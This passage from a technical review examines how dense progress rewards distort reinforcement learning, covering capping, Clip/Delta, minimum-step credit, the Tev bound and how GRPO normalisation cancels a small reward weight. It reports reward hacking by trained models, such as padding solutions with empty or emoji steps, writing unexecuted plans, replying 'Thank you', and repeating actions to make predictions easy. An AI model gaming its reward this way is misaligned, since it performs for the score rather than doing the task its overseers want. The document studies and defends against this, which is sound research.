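Training can make a gate less effective. Suppose the gate catches 80% of the reward model's errors in ordinary rollouts. The agent gets no reward from those errors, so training doesn't reinforce the behaviour that triggers them, but it still gets rewarded for the other 20%. As the policy learns to visit the states where it gets that reward, the errors that the gate misses make up a growing share of the errors it encounters. The 80% measured before training may therefore be a poor estimate of how many errors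 the gate catches in the trained policy's rollouts.

STDR has two checks for unfamiliar (out-of-distribution) situations. In one, a network reconstructs the latest images, and if the reconstruction error is too large, the system sets the stage back to the beginning. The other measures how far the features of the current image are from those of the demonstrations. As this distance grows, the system relies less on its trained progress estimate and more on the progress values of similar demonstration images. Beyond a fixed distance, it gives no reward for progress within the stage.

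STDR did better than two rewards based on image similarity on all 14 simulated tasks. When the task was picking up a cube, its success rate was 63.2%, compared with 1.0% for the success reward alone and 96.1% for a hand-designed dense reward. Yang, Chen and colleagues tested the system without its stages, its progress estimate and its grasp check, but they report no test without the two checks for unfamiliar images, so it is unclear how much those two checks contributed.

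Neither check would probably catch the arm that holds the cup above the shelf, because every successful demonstration passes through that position and the image is familiar. A long pause there might look unusual over a sequence of frames, but some demonstrations may contain pauses too. The checks also use the same camera images as the progress model, so if those images don't show whether the gripper has a firm hold, neither the checks nor the model can determine it.

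A more independent check would use information that the progress model doesn't have, such as readings from a force sensor in the gripper or records in a website's database. It could still be wrong, but it would be less likely to be wrong in the same situations as the progress model. A success detector can be such a check if it has its own source of information. Some designers give the progress reward only when the detector accepts the result. The section on gates covers this approach.

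## Does capping the progress reward limit the damage?

A cap limits how much reward any error in the progress model can add, so that even a failed rollout the model scores far too high earns less than a successful one. Unlike a confidence gate, which misses some errors, a cap doesn't need to detect them. The cap has to apply to the whole rollout, because an agent that can add steps could still accumulate too much reward under a per-step cap.

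Suppose each step's progress score, from 0 to 1, is multiplied by a weight of 0.05, so no step can earn more than a twentieth of the reward for success. An agent that fails after 40 steps, each scoring 0.6, still collects 40 × 0.05 × 0.6 = 1.2, which is more than the reward of 1 for success. Fang and colleagues avoided this problem on LIBERO by setting the weight according to the longest permitted episode, which limited the total progress reward per rollout. A language model often controls how many steps its answer has, so it can learn to earn more by writing more steps.

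### How a language model padded its answers

*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports this behaviour in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics problems. A correct final answer earned 5, and a process reward model added a score between 0 and 1 for each step of the solution.

Gao and colleagues labeled the process model's training data by having another language model continue each partial solution eight times. A step counted as correct if at least one continuation reached the right answer. This label shows whether the solution can still reach the right answer, but not whether the step contributed anything. A step that adds nothing can therefore be labeled correct if it follows a correct start.

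The policy learned to write such steps. Asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, it wrote "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers" without working anything out, and these steps scored 0.98 and 0.97. It then continued with steps of a single word or an emoji. These scored 0.12 to 0.20, but each added to the total, which reached 146.42, while a correct answer added only 5.

Gao and colleagues measured the effect on MATH, a standard set of competition problems. The model solved 24.90% of them before training and 30.58% after training on the success reward alone. With the process reward added, it solved 11.16% after the first pass through the training data, and later passes made it worse. Adding the wrong progress reward lowered true success by at least 19 percentage points compared with using the success reward alone, even though the success reward was present throughout.

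Simple corrections for length did not reliably help. Gao and colleagues padded a correct solution in three ways: adding nonsense steps, repeating a middle step, or repeating the last sentence. Even with a fixed penalty per step, the padded version could still earn a higher return than the original in all three cases. Dividing the process reward by the number of steps failed when the last sentence was repeated often enough.

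### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues then proposed two changes to the step scores. Let *rₖ* be the process model's score for step *k* of a solution with *K* steps. The first change, Clip, chooses a threshold η and replaces each score with

min(*rₖ* − η, 0)

If η is 0.9, a step that scores 0.95 earns 0 and a step that scores 0.6 earns −0.3. No step can earn a positive reward, so padding with extra steps can't raise the total reward.

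The second change, Delta, subtracts the next step's score from the current one:

- *rₖ* − *rₖ₊₁* for every step before the last two
- *rₖ* for the second-to-last step
- 0 for the last step, where the success reward takes over

The process rewards from any step onwards sum to that step's own score, because the later scores cancel, so further steps can't increase the sum. Over the whole solution, the process reward adds up to the first step's score, which is at most 1, or a fifth of the reward for a correct answer (λ = 0.2 in the notation used so far).

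Clip alone limits how much a rollout can gain from the process reward, but not how much it can lose. With η at 0.9, a correct solution in 20 steps that each score 0.6 would lose 6 in process reward and gain 5 for being correct, so its total reward would be lower than that of a wrong answer in one confident step. When Delta is applied after Clip, the total process reward lies between −η and 0, so a correct solution always gets a higher total reward than an incorrect one.

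| Training reward | Accuracy on MATH (%) |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.90 |
| Success only | 30.58 |
| Success and raw process reward, after one pass | 11.16 |
| Success and process reward with Clip | 30.30 |
| Success and process reward with Delta | 30.68 |
| Success and process reward with Clip and Delta | 31.44 |

The two changes together removed the damage but added little else. The gain over rewarding success alone was 0.86 percentage points, or 43 of the 5,000 test problems, which could be chance. Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison on five more models of up to 7 billion parameters, and the difference ranged from −0.42 to +0.68 points. When the models sampled their answers at random instead of always choosing the most likely next word, all six did slightly better with the process reward, by 0.41 to 1.84 points.

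### Averages and minimums

Adding up step scores still caused trouble after 2024. In one experiment in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025), a process reward model scored every turn of a conversation between agents. Training collapsed after about 30 steps, which the paper attributes to reward hacking.

An average score can't exceed 1 however long the answer is, but an agent can still manipulate it. If one step of a three-step answer is wrong, the share of correct steps is 0.67, and adding 17 trivial correct steps raises it to 0.95. *ScalePRM* (2025) found that when the average step score made up 40% of the reward, models split simple operations into far more steps than they needed. In another version, which divided the step reward by the number of steps, models put the entire solution into a single step and received a perfect score of 1.

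A sum also lets a few high-scoring steps make up for a wrong one, as Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, point out. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, therefore score a solution by its worst step. In their method, PURE, the worst step and every step before it receive the credit

min(*r₁*, *r₂*, …, *rₙ*)

and the steps after the worst one receive 0. To fit this into ordinary training software, PURE multiplies each score by a weight that is much larger for low scores than for high ones, then adds up the results:

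*rᵢ*\* = *rᵢ* · exp(−*rᵢ*/*T*) / [exp(−*r₁*/*T*) + … + exp(−*rₙ*/*T*)]

With *T* at 0.1, the sum is close to the lowest step score. The weights add up to 1, so the sum cannot exceed the highest step score, however many steps there are.

Cheng and colleagues compared this with ordinary addition on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that averaged 39.5% on five benchmarks before training. When the scores were added together, training collapsed at step 25, and the model's average had fallen to about 30% by step 80. The model had learned to write out plans for a solution, which scored well, without carrying them out. Training collapsed even when a tenth of the problems also carried a reward for a verified correct answer.

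With the minimum, the same model reached 49.3% without verified answers and 53.3% with verified answers for a tenth of the problems. Training on verified answers alone, for all the problems, gave 48.3%. Most of the five-point advantage from combining the two rewards comes from one benchmark of 40 problems, on which the combined method solved nine more. On the other four benchmarks, the average difference is 0.6 points. But the combined method also scored higher with two other starting models, by 3.8 and 2.7 points. On one benchmark, the runs with a process reward matched the accuracy of training on verified answers alone in about 30% as many steps.

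These scores come from the best saved version of each model, so they don't reflect what happened later in training. Without verified answers, the process reward kept rising after about step 270 while true correctness fell sharply. The model had begun to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The process model scores each step using only the text up to that point, with no information about whether anything follows, so it doesn't penalize a polite sentence. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that relied on the process reward alone.

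The minimum therefore stops an agent from gaining by padding, but it can reward an agent for skipping difficult steps. Verified answers for a tenth of the problems were enough to prevent this in the main experiments, though they did not prevent every collapse. In a run with the process reward doubled, the answer checker began to accept long, repetitive solutions at training step 361, and accuracy fell sharply within five steps.

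### How much success a capped reward can still cost

If the progress reward is capped over the whole rollout and the success reward is reliable, we can calculate the largest loss. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) do this in *TEV* for Tev, a method for training language-model agents on long computer tasks, such as rebuilding a shop's database from damaged files. Because they create each task from a complete correct solution, a program can compare the agent's files with the hidden solution after every turn and compute a potential Φ between 0 and 1.

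The program gives each stage of the work no more credit than the weakest stage it depends on. A correct summary built on a wrong table of sales earns nothing, for example. The reward for each turn is the change in Φ multiplied by λ. Φ starts at 0, and Hu and colleagues keep its final value, so

return = S + λΦ(final)

Every run used an untuned λ of 0.25. A successful rollout has a Φ of 1 and returns 1.25, while a failed one returns at most 0.25, so every success returns more than any failure.

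The same ranking does not hold for policies, which succeed on some attempts and fail on others. Suppose policy 1 succeeds with probability *p₁* and policy 2 with a higher probability *p₂*. Let Φ₁ and Φ₂ be the average final potentials of their failed rollouts. Their average returns are

J₁ = *p₁*(1 + λ) + (1 − *p₁*)λΦ₁

J₂ = *p₂*(1 + λ) + (1 − *p₂*)λΦ₂

Policy 1 has its best chance of earning more when its failures all look complete (Φ₁ = 1) and the other policy's failures show no progress at all (Φ₂ = 0). In that case,

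J₁ − J₂ = λ(1 − *p₁*) − (*p₂* − *p₁*)(1 + λ)

This is positive only if

*p₂* − *p₁* < λ(1 − *p₁*)/(1 + λ)

The right-hand side is largest when *p₁* is 0. With λ at 0.25, that maximum is 0.2, so the less successful policy can earn more only if its success rate is less than 20 percentage points lower.

For example, a policy that never succeeds but always appears to have finished the task earns 0.25 on average. A policy that succeeds 15% of the time and otherwise makes no progress earns 0.15 × 1.25 = 0.1875, so the reward favours the policy that never succeeds. If the second policy succeeded 25% of the time, it would earn 0.3125 and the reward would favour it instead. A milder case of the same problem is the arm that earns more by holding the cup above the shelf than by risking dropping it.

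Some failed rollouts look complete. In one group of eight rollouts by a trained Tev model, one built the whole database but never submitted it, and had a Φ of 1 and an S of 0.

Tev's bound assumes that every successful rollout has a Φ of 1. A learned progress model may give some successes a low score, which weakens the bound. If we know only that the score lies between 0 and 1, a policy with success probability *p* earns at least *p* and at most *p* + λ. A less successful policy can then earn more if its success probability is less than λ lower. The table shows how far success could fall, with λ at 0.25, if training found the policy with the highest return.

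| Highest success rate any policy can reach | Lowest possible success rate if successes always score 1 | Lowest possible success rate if successes may score anything from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 37.5% | 25% |
| 80% | 75% | 55% |
| 100% | 100% | 75% |

Unlike the limit based on the error per step, this limit does not grow with rollout length, and it holds however wrong the progress model is. However, it requires S to be correct, and it offers the least protection on hard tasks, which most need a progress reward. If the best policy succeeds 15% of the time, a cap of 0.25 still permits losing all of that success. Before training, Hu and colleagues' 27-billion-parameter model solved about 3% of its training tasks.

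A smaller λ lowers the limit. At λ = 0.05, the largest possible loss under Tev's assumption is just under 5 percentage points. However, common training methods rescale returns within each group, which can cancel the effect of a small λ when every rollout fails, as described in the next section.

### What happened when Tev was trained

Hu and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on the same tasks with different rewards to separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the training tasks. They tested each version on 18 long computing and mathematics tasks, with five attempts at each. These tasks have their own graders, which give partial credit, so the table lists both the average score and the share of tasks solved completely.

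| Training reward | Average score | Average of best score in five | Solved, per attempt | Solved at least once in five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Success only | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Success and changes in Φ (Tev) | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Success and Φ itself on every turn | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Training on success alone produced no measurable gain. Tev's reward raised the average score, but the evidence that it produced more complete successes is weak. The difference between 0.06 and 0.07 is about one rollout in 90, and the difference between 0.06 and 0.11 is one task in 18. The comparison also used only one training run per reward. The gain in complete solutions disappeared when Hu and colleagues kept the same reward but compared each turn with an average over whole rollouts instead of with the same turn in other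 rollouts.

Tev's reward more clearly reduced computation. The training procedure discards groups in which all returns are equal and replaces them with new ones. A training step took 16.7 GPU-hours with the success reward alone and 9.0 with Tev's reward.

Rewarding the agent with Φ itself on every turn made rollouts longer, and more of them reached the length limit before the agent submitted anything. The average score did not fall, but this behaviour is expected when the reward is capped per turn but not per rollout.

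Larger models improved more. The 27-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 12% to 16% of attempts on the same 18 tasks, and from 4% to 10% on a harder set that Hu and colleagues had not based their training tasks on. A 320-billion-parameter model rose from 29% to 37% on the harder set. These figures compare trained models with untrained ones, so they don't show how much of the gain came from the progress reward.

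Hu and colleagues argue that any serious distortion would show up in their results, since they measure success with a strict test and include a success-only run for comparison. The results make a large loss unlikely. But Tev computes Φ from the correct solution and checks the scoring program against known tricks before training, so its potential is far more accurate than most learned progress models. The experiment therefore shows that a capped progress reward can work when the score is nearly right, but it is weak evidence about what happens when the score is badly wrong.

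### The best-scoring policy may not be the one training finds

Tev's bound compares the average returns of finished policies. Training may never find the policy with the highest return, so the outcome can be better or worse than the bound implies.

*SpeechGym* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a voice agent for customer service with a reward that had no effective cap. The agent gained 0.1 for each successful call to a software tool, such as a booking database, lost 0.1 for each failed call, and gained 1 for completing the task. It could take up to 50 steps, so a failed conversation full of successful but pointless lookups could earn as much as 5 before discounting. The agent did not learn to exploit this. On a separate benchmark, its success rate rose from 24% to 53%, while the average number of turns fell from 26 to 24. Perhaps it never tried enough unnecessary lookups to discover that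 they increased its reward, or training stopped before it could.

*RLVP* (2026) similarly concludes that the benefit of a dense potential depends on the optimiser and on whether the policy can reach the states that earn it, as well as on the reward itself.

Training can also lose far more than the bound allows. Suppose the arm at first places the cup in only 5% of its attempts to let go, but could reach 60% with practice. Letting go then earns 0.0625 on average at the start, compared with 0.225 for holding the cup above the shelf. Training therefore makes letting go less likely, so the arm gets less of the practice it needs. At a 60% success rate, letting go would earn 0.75, far more than holding the cup, even under the flawed reward. If the arm still settles on holding, the loss is 60 percentage points, while the bound allows at most 10. With the success reward alone, holding would earn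 nothing, so letting go would earn more even at a 5% success rate.

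## Why can a small, capped progress reward still take over training?

The cap on a progress reward limits the return, but the policy update uses the advantage, and a common way of calculating advantages can undo the cap. A progress reward one hundredth the size of the success reward can then change the policy as much as a success would.

### How the division cancels λ

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) gives each of the G rollouts in a group the advantage

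advantage = (return − group mean) / (group standard deviation + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The division gives tasks with large and small differences in return a similar influence on training.

Suppose four rollouts all fail, with progress credits P of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. S is 0 for all of them, so each return is λP. The group mean is 0.4λ and the standard deviation is 0.141λ. Each advantage is the return minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation, so λ cancels.

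| Progress credit P | Return if λ = 0.25 | Return if λ = 0.0025 | Advantage in either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.0005 | −1.41 |
| 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.0010 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.0010 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.0015 | 1.41 |

Suppose that in three of four attempts the arm never picks up the cup, and in the fourth it holds the cup above the shelf until the end. The returns are 0, 0, 0 and 0.225, and the fourth attempt has an advantage of 1.73. With the success reward alone, one success among four attempts would also have an advantage of 1.73. Training therefore reinforces holding the cup as strongly as it would a verified success.

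If one of the other three attempts places the cup, the returns become 1.25, 0.225, 0 and 0. The advantage of holding falls to −0.28, so training discourages it. The cap keeps the progress reward from dominating this group because most of the spread in returns comes from the success.

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, derive the general formula for a bonus added to a task reward. In the notation used here, with a bar for the group mean, it is

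advantage = [(S − S̄) + λ(P − P̄)] / √(Var S + 2λ Cov(S, P) + λ² Var P)

When every rollout fails, S doesn't vary, and the formula reduces to (P − P̄)/√(Var P).

Li and colleagues studied a bonus for short answers instead of a progress reward. At every λ they tried, the model quickly shortened its answers and its task reward fell. When they multiplied the task reward by the length score, so that a wrong answer earned nothing however short, the task reward kept improving. This comparison doesn't show that the division caused the fall, since writing less is an easy way to earn the bonus under almost any method.

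### How often every rollout fails

If each rollout in a group of G succeeds independently with probability *p*, all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^G. Hu and colleagues calculate that when G is 8, this probability is 66% for *p* = 0.05 and 92% for *p* = 0.01. With 16 rollouts, it is still 44% for *p* = 0.05.

With the success reward alone, these groups teach nothing. A graded reward changes that almost completely, as Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *Explorer-Zero*, prove for a method that gives failed rollouts credit for verified subtasks. If *qⱼ* is the probability that a failed rollout completes *j* of the K subtasks, the rewards in an all-fail group are identical with probability

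*q₀*^G + *q₁*^G + … + *q_K*^G

If failed rollouts complete none, one or two subtasks equally often, the chance that eight failed rollouts all complete the same number is about 0.05%. At a 5% success rate, all eight rollouts fail in about two-thirds of groups. Without a progress reward, these groups provide no training signal. With one, almost all of them provide a signal based on progress alone, with no success reward to counteract the progress reward's errors.

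The division can even reverse which behaviour training favours. Suppose the arm holds the cup above the shelf in half of its rollouts and lets go in the other half. Letting go succeeds 5% of the time and otherwise scores 0. With λ at 0.0025, letting go returns about 0.05 on average and holding returns about 0.002. But about 82% of groups of eight contain no success. If the arm holds the cup in four rollouts of such a group and lets go in the other four, holding has an advantage of 1 and letting go has an advantage of −1. In a group with one success, the success has an advantage of about 2.65 and every other rollout about −0.38. Averaged over all groups, the advantage is roughly 0.7 for holding and −0.7 for letting go. Training therefore makes the arm hold the cup more often, although the average reward for letting go is more than 20 times as high.

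Random errors in a progress score are amplified in the same way. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, for a given amount of noise, the smallest possible error in GRPO's update is inversely proportional to the variance of the returns. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gives an example from training a language model to recommend products. The reward for a recommendation was the share of respondents who had chosen the same item, so two rollouts could differ by a single respondent out of 40. After the division, that one vote counted as much as agreement from all 40. One training run diverged after about 850 steps, but another model trained normally once the method also controlled the length of its lists, so the paper treats the amplification as a worst case, not a typical outcome.

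### An agent rewarded for predicting what it would see

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) is the most detailed test of this effect. Wang compared 74 training runs and registered predictions before the corresponding runs finished by publishing a digital fingerprint of each prediction's text. The main experiments used ALFWorld's household tasks and three Qwen3 language models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

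At each step, the agent wrote down what it expected to see next, such as its location and whether a container would be open. A program compared this with the actual observation and produced a score Φ between 0 and 1. The agent received the change in the score, multiplied by λ:

reward at step *t* = λ(Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁)

Like a progress model, this setup gives frequent rewards for something that often accompanies competence but can also rise without it, although no learned judge was involved. An agent can predict its surroundings well because it understands them, or because it stays in one place and repeats itself. The paper's title refers to an old puzzle about why a creature that wants to avoid surprises wouldn't sit in a dark room.

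The progress reward was very small. Success earned 10 and λ was normally 0.1, equivalent to a shaping coefficient of 0.01 when success is worth 1. The changes in Φ also cancel over a rollout, so on that scale they could shift the return by at most 0.01 in either direction. If we ignore a separate penalty for invalid actions, a return-maximising policy could lose at most 2 percentage points of success to the progress reward.

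However, Ng and colleagues' invariance theorem does not cover this reward, because the score depends on the agent's own predictions as well as on the state, and because Wang did not set the final potential to zero.

Unlike the worked examples above, Wang's software treated each step as a separate sample and took the mean and standard deviation over all the steps in a group, which is up to 200 values for four rollouts of up to 50 steps. The largest possible advantage among *n* values is (*n* − 1)/√*n*, which is 1.5 for four rollouts but about 14 for 200 steps. In all-fail groups, Wang measured positive and negative advantages of 5 to 9 in size.

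Pooling the steps also weakens the protection that cancellation provides. A step that raises the score earns a reward, but the later fall that cancels it counts against a different step. The previous score is already fixed when the agent acts, so the agent earns more on the current step by making the next observation easier to predict.

### What Wang proved, and under what condition

Wang's Proposition 1 extends the cancellation to a return that also includes penalties. In an all-fail group, let *s* be a rollout's accumulated change in Φ and *q* its accumulated penalty for invalid actions. The advantage is

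[λ(*s* − *s̄*) − (*q* − *q̄*)] / (σ + ε)

where σ is the standard deviation of λ*s* − *q* in the group. If the spread of λ*s* is much larger than both the spread of the penalties and ε, this approaches

(*s* − *s̄*) / σₛ

and λ has no effect. If the penalties have much the larger spread, the advantage depends almost entirely on them, again regardless of λ. Only when the two spreads are comparable does changing λ make much difference.

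Since ε is one millionth, it would matter only if λ were extremely small. The penalties are a more serious qualification. Each invalid action subtracted 0.1 from the reward, while prediction could add at most 0.01 per step at the smallest λ Wang tried. A group with a few invalid actions may therefore have fallen outside the proposition's condition. Wang did not record how much of the spread came from penalties and how much from prediction, and argues instead from the comparison runs, which had the same penalties but no prediction reward and did not collapse.

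### Collapse at every coefficient and model size

Wang trained the 4-billion-parameter model with λ at 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The largest advantages in all-fail groups were about 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2, so a smaller λ did not appear to reduce them. In checks near the end of training, the success rates were 1.0%, 0.0% and 1.0%, compared with 49.5% with the success reward alone.

The collapse also occurred at all three model sizes. The success rates below come from 140 test games after training.

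| Model size | Success reward only | With prediction reward | Training step of first check with no successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 17.9% | 0.0% | 30 |
| 4 billion | 42.9% | 0.7% | 85 |
| 8 billion | 45.0% | 0.0% | 65 |

The success rates of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models rose to 34.4% and 40.6% in checks around steps 20 to 25, then fell. A designer who had stopped the experiment before the decline would have seen no sign of a problem.

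Wang replayed 12 rollouts of the collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter model. The model repeated its previous action 93% of the time, compared with 21% for a healthy model of the same size, and visited an average of 1.25 locations instead of 4.6. Its predictions were perfect, and only 0.5% of its actions were invalid, compared with 17.3% for the healthy model, but it solved no tasks.

The decline reinforced itself because as the agent explored less, it succeeded less often, which left more groups with only prediction to learn from. In a run with eight rollouts per group, the share of all-fail groups rose from a little over half to 100%, while in the healthy runs it fell to about 25%. Larger groups did not prevent this. With the total number of rollouts held constant, groups of 4, 8 and 16 first reached zero success at steps 85, 135 and 80.

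The prediction reward can also take over without all-fail groups. WebShop, a simulated online store, gives partial scores for products that match some of a customer's requirements, so attempts in a group can earn different returns even when none finds a perfect match. The prediction reward still lowered the rate of perfect matches from 60.4% to 1.0% with a small catalogue and from 29.2% to 0.5% with a large one. The partial scores apparently varied too little within a group to outweigh the prediction reward.

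### Which changes prevented the collapse

Wang then changed one part of the method at a time, using the 4-billion-parameter model in ALFWorld. The table gives average success over the last six checks during training.

| Training method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Success reward only | 49.5% |
| Prediction reward added | 1.0% |
| Prediction reward added, no division by the standard deviation | 51.6% |
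| Success reward only, no division by the standard deviation | 52.6% |
| Prediction reward added, all-fail groups discarded | 39.6% |
| Random reward with the same variance added | 23.4% |
| Prediction reward normalised separately and capped | 31.2% |

Dropping the division by the standard deviation was enough to prevent the collapse. The method still subtracted the group mean, but the prediction reward now contributed advantages of only about 0.1. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains that for other reward adjustments too, subtracting the mean preserves a change in scale, while dividing by the standard deviation removes it.

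After this change, the prediction reward no longer did harm, but Wang found no evidence that it helped. Success was 51.6% with the reward and 52.6% without it. In the larger test of 140 games, success was 52.9% with the reward and 57.9% without it, with overlapping margins of error.

Discarding all-fail groups kept the division but removed the groups where it did the most harm. It also discarded 23% to 77% of the training samples at each step. Wang calls the result a partial rescue because it was about ten points below the run with success reward alone. The shortfall may be smaller, since repeating the success-only run with different random seeds gave results from 39.1% to 51.6%. In the 140-game test, discarding the groups gave 40.7%, compared with 42.9% for the success-only run with the same seed.

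Wang replaced the prediction score with random numbers that varied by the same amount, which helps to distinguish damage caused by noise from damage caused by reward hacking. The agent could not raise these numbers, so there was no reward hacking. The amplified noise still lowered success by 26 percentage points, but success fell permanently to zero only when the agent could control the reward.

Normalising the two rewards separately also did badly. In the 140-game test, two runs reached 27.9% and 32.1%, against 42.9% and 40.7% for success alone. The separate division kept stretching even very small differences in prediction up to the cap. Without any division, the progress reward's contribution could shrink as those differences shrank.

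The order of events matters too. Wang took a model that had already collapsed, removed the division and trained it for another 50 steps. It failed every game in all 11 checks. Nothing in its rollouts was succeeding, so there was nothing for the success reward to reinforce. (The next section covers the runs in which Wang faded the reward out, and a later one covers those that used prediction as a side objective.)

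### Why some dense rewards survive the division

Wang's frequent reward for expressing confidence did not cause a collapse. The agent soon expressed full confidence all the time, so the reward stopped varying within groups and the division had little to amplify. The agent's success rate matched the baseline during training but was somewhat lower, at 38.6%, in the larger test.

Wang concludes that a reward is dangerous when it keeps varying within groups and is the main source of variation there. This is useful to monitor, but Wang developed the rule partly in response to failed predictions. Wang had expected that rewarding only improvements in prediction accuracy would be safe, because improvements should stop once the agent predicts perfectly. Instead, accuracy levelled off at about 92% and kept fluctuating, the agent kept collecting rewards for each recovery, and success ended at 28.1%.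 Wang had also predicted that the largest model would take the longest to collapse, but the mid-sized model did.

Fan and colleagues show that dense rewards and GRPO can work together. Their voice agent earned or lost 0.1 for each tool call, and their method divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. In their example, four failed conversations with rewards of 0.30, −0.10, 0.20 and 0.10 get advantages of about 1.18, −1.52, 0.51 and −0.17. These advantages would be the same if each call were worth a thousandth as much. The agent's success still rose substantially, presumably because successful tool calls were a good enough guide to the task, at least for as long as training lasted.

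Hu and colleagues make this argument in reply to Wang. They agree that in an all-fail group λ cancels and the potential becomes the whole objective, but they consider this safe for Tev "only because Φ is exact progress". They tested 24 groups of eight rollouts on versions of their database task. None of the 192 rollouts succeeded, yet Φ varied within every group. Training could therefore favour rollouts that had rebuilt more of the database correctly, which is much closer to the goal than predicting the next observation.

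An accurate score makes a takeover far less harmful, but even an exact score can rank the wrong failure first. The Tev rollout that built the whole database without submitting it had the highest Φ a failure can have. If every rollout in its group failed, training would reinforce everything it did, including not submitting.

Tev's results also may not test the effect. Hu and colleagues include the division when they define the advantage, but their training recipe describes only subtracting the group's average return at the same turn. If they left the division out, their λ of 0.25 kept its intended weight in all-fail groups, and the good results are weak evidence about what happens when λ cancels.

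### Rewards for looking busy

A progress score can be accurate about what it measures and still be a poor guide to success. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes this problem in the SWE-bench runs from the opening section. The model trained on about 280 bugs. In the first run, which used GRPO and rewarded only passing tests, its answers shrank to about four tokens within 30 steps.

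Later runs added rewards for output length, the number of commands, the commands' printed results and changes to the code. These rewards gave failed rollouts different returns, so fewer groups were wasted. Together with several other changes, they helped keep training stable. The last run continued for 146 steps without collapsing, but test passes stayed near 5%.

Verma thinks the added rewards encouraged activity instead of repair. So few tests passed that most rollouts differed mainly in activity. This explanation is plausible, but the runs don't establish it. The average reward was 0.196 at step 16 and 0.181 at the end, so the model doesn't seem to have become much better at collecting the activity rewards either. Verma also lists the model's limited ability and the small number of bugs as likely causes. The runs show that making all-fail groups informative is not enough to produce learning,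 but they are weaker evidence that the added rewards reduced success.

### What carries over to PPO and to robots

The exact cancellation depends on dividing by the spread within a group, and Wang tested several methods that don't do this. PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains a second network, a critic, to predict the return and uses those predictions to calculate advantages. With the same prediction reward, PPO reached 37.5% and did not collapse. Wang had no PPO run without the prediction reward, so the result doesn't show whether the reward lowered success.

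RLOO and REINFORCE++ were also run with and without the prediction reward. RLOO, which subtracts the average of the other rollouts but doesn't divide by the spread, reached 40.6% with the reward and 44.8% without it. REINFORCE++, which divides by the spread over the whole batch of tasks, reached 48.4% with it and 55.2% without it. Both differences are within the variation Wang saw between repeated runs. GiGPO, which compares individual steps but still divides within groups, fell to zero. Each result comes from a single run, but together they suggest that dividing within groups is the cause.

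Dividing over a whole batch offers less protection when successes are very rare. Wang's batches held 32 rollouts, and about 19% of batches that size would contain no success at a 5% success rate, rising to about 72% at a 1% rate. In those batches λ cancels just as it does in an all-fail group. Many PPO programs also normalise advantages over a batch, so they could have the same problem early in training.

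Optimisers such as Adam, which most training software uses, can have a milder version of this effect. They divide each update by the recent size of the gradient, so a long stretch without any success can enlarge the influence of a small progress reward even if the advantages themselves are small. Wang used an optimiser of this type in every run, including those that survived, so this effect evidently wasn't enough to make those runs collapse.

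Wang's experiments involved only text-based environments and one family of language models. For a robot, the training algorithm probably matters more than the hardware. The same arithmetic would apply to a robot policy trained with GRPO, and the arm that holds the cup above the shelf has the kind of reward that Wang found most dangerous, one that the agent can control and that varies among its failed attempts. Many robot-learning methods instead estimate the future reward for each action without comparing groups of rollouts, so λ keeps its nominal weight. With λ at 0.0025, an arm that has accurate estimates will let go of the cup even if that succeeds only 5% of the time. Before the first success, though, such a robot has no evidence that letting go ever succeeds, and even a tiny reward for holding the cup can determine what it practises.

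## Does fading the progress reward out remove its influence?

A designer can use the progress reward early in training, then anneal the shaping coefficient λ to zero for the last part of training. Under the plain weighted sum with λ at 0.25, holding the cup above the shelf returned more than letting go if letting go succeeded less than 18% of the time. For any λ, this threshold is 0.9λ/(1 + λ), so it falls to 8% at λ = 0.1 and 0.9% at λ = 0.01. When λ reaches zero, letting go is better at any success rate above zero.

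Once the progress reward has faded out, the remaining reward favours the same policy as success alone, however wrong the progress model was. No cap on the progress reward achieves this. But the policy starts this final stage of training with behaviour it learned under the earlier reward, and a robot arm that has almost stopped letting go of objects rarely gets evidence that letting go works.

### Keeping the advice separate

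In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) studied how to fade out an extra reward of any form, which they call advice. An earlier method was meant to convert such advice into a potential while the agent was learning. They found a mistake in the method's proof and tested the method on a four-cell grid, with advice that rewarded moves away from the goal. The agent never settled on the best route, even with much more random exploration. With a corrected version, the agent found the best route, but it learned more slowly than an agent without advice, even when the advice was good.

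Their own method, Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping (PIES), leaves the reward unchanged. The agent keeps one estimate, Q, of the future task reward for each action in each state, and a separate estimate, B, of the future advice reward. It usually chooses the action with the highest value of

Q(*s*, *a*) + ξB(*s*, *a*)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero. Q never includes the advice, so the agent has no advice reward to unlearn. If the agent has found no success by the time ξ reaches zero, its Q estimates are all still at their starting value, and it explores much as a new agent would. A policy network trained directly on S + λP doesn't keep the two rewards separate, because both change the same network parameters.

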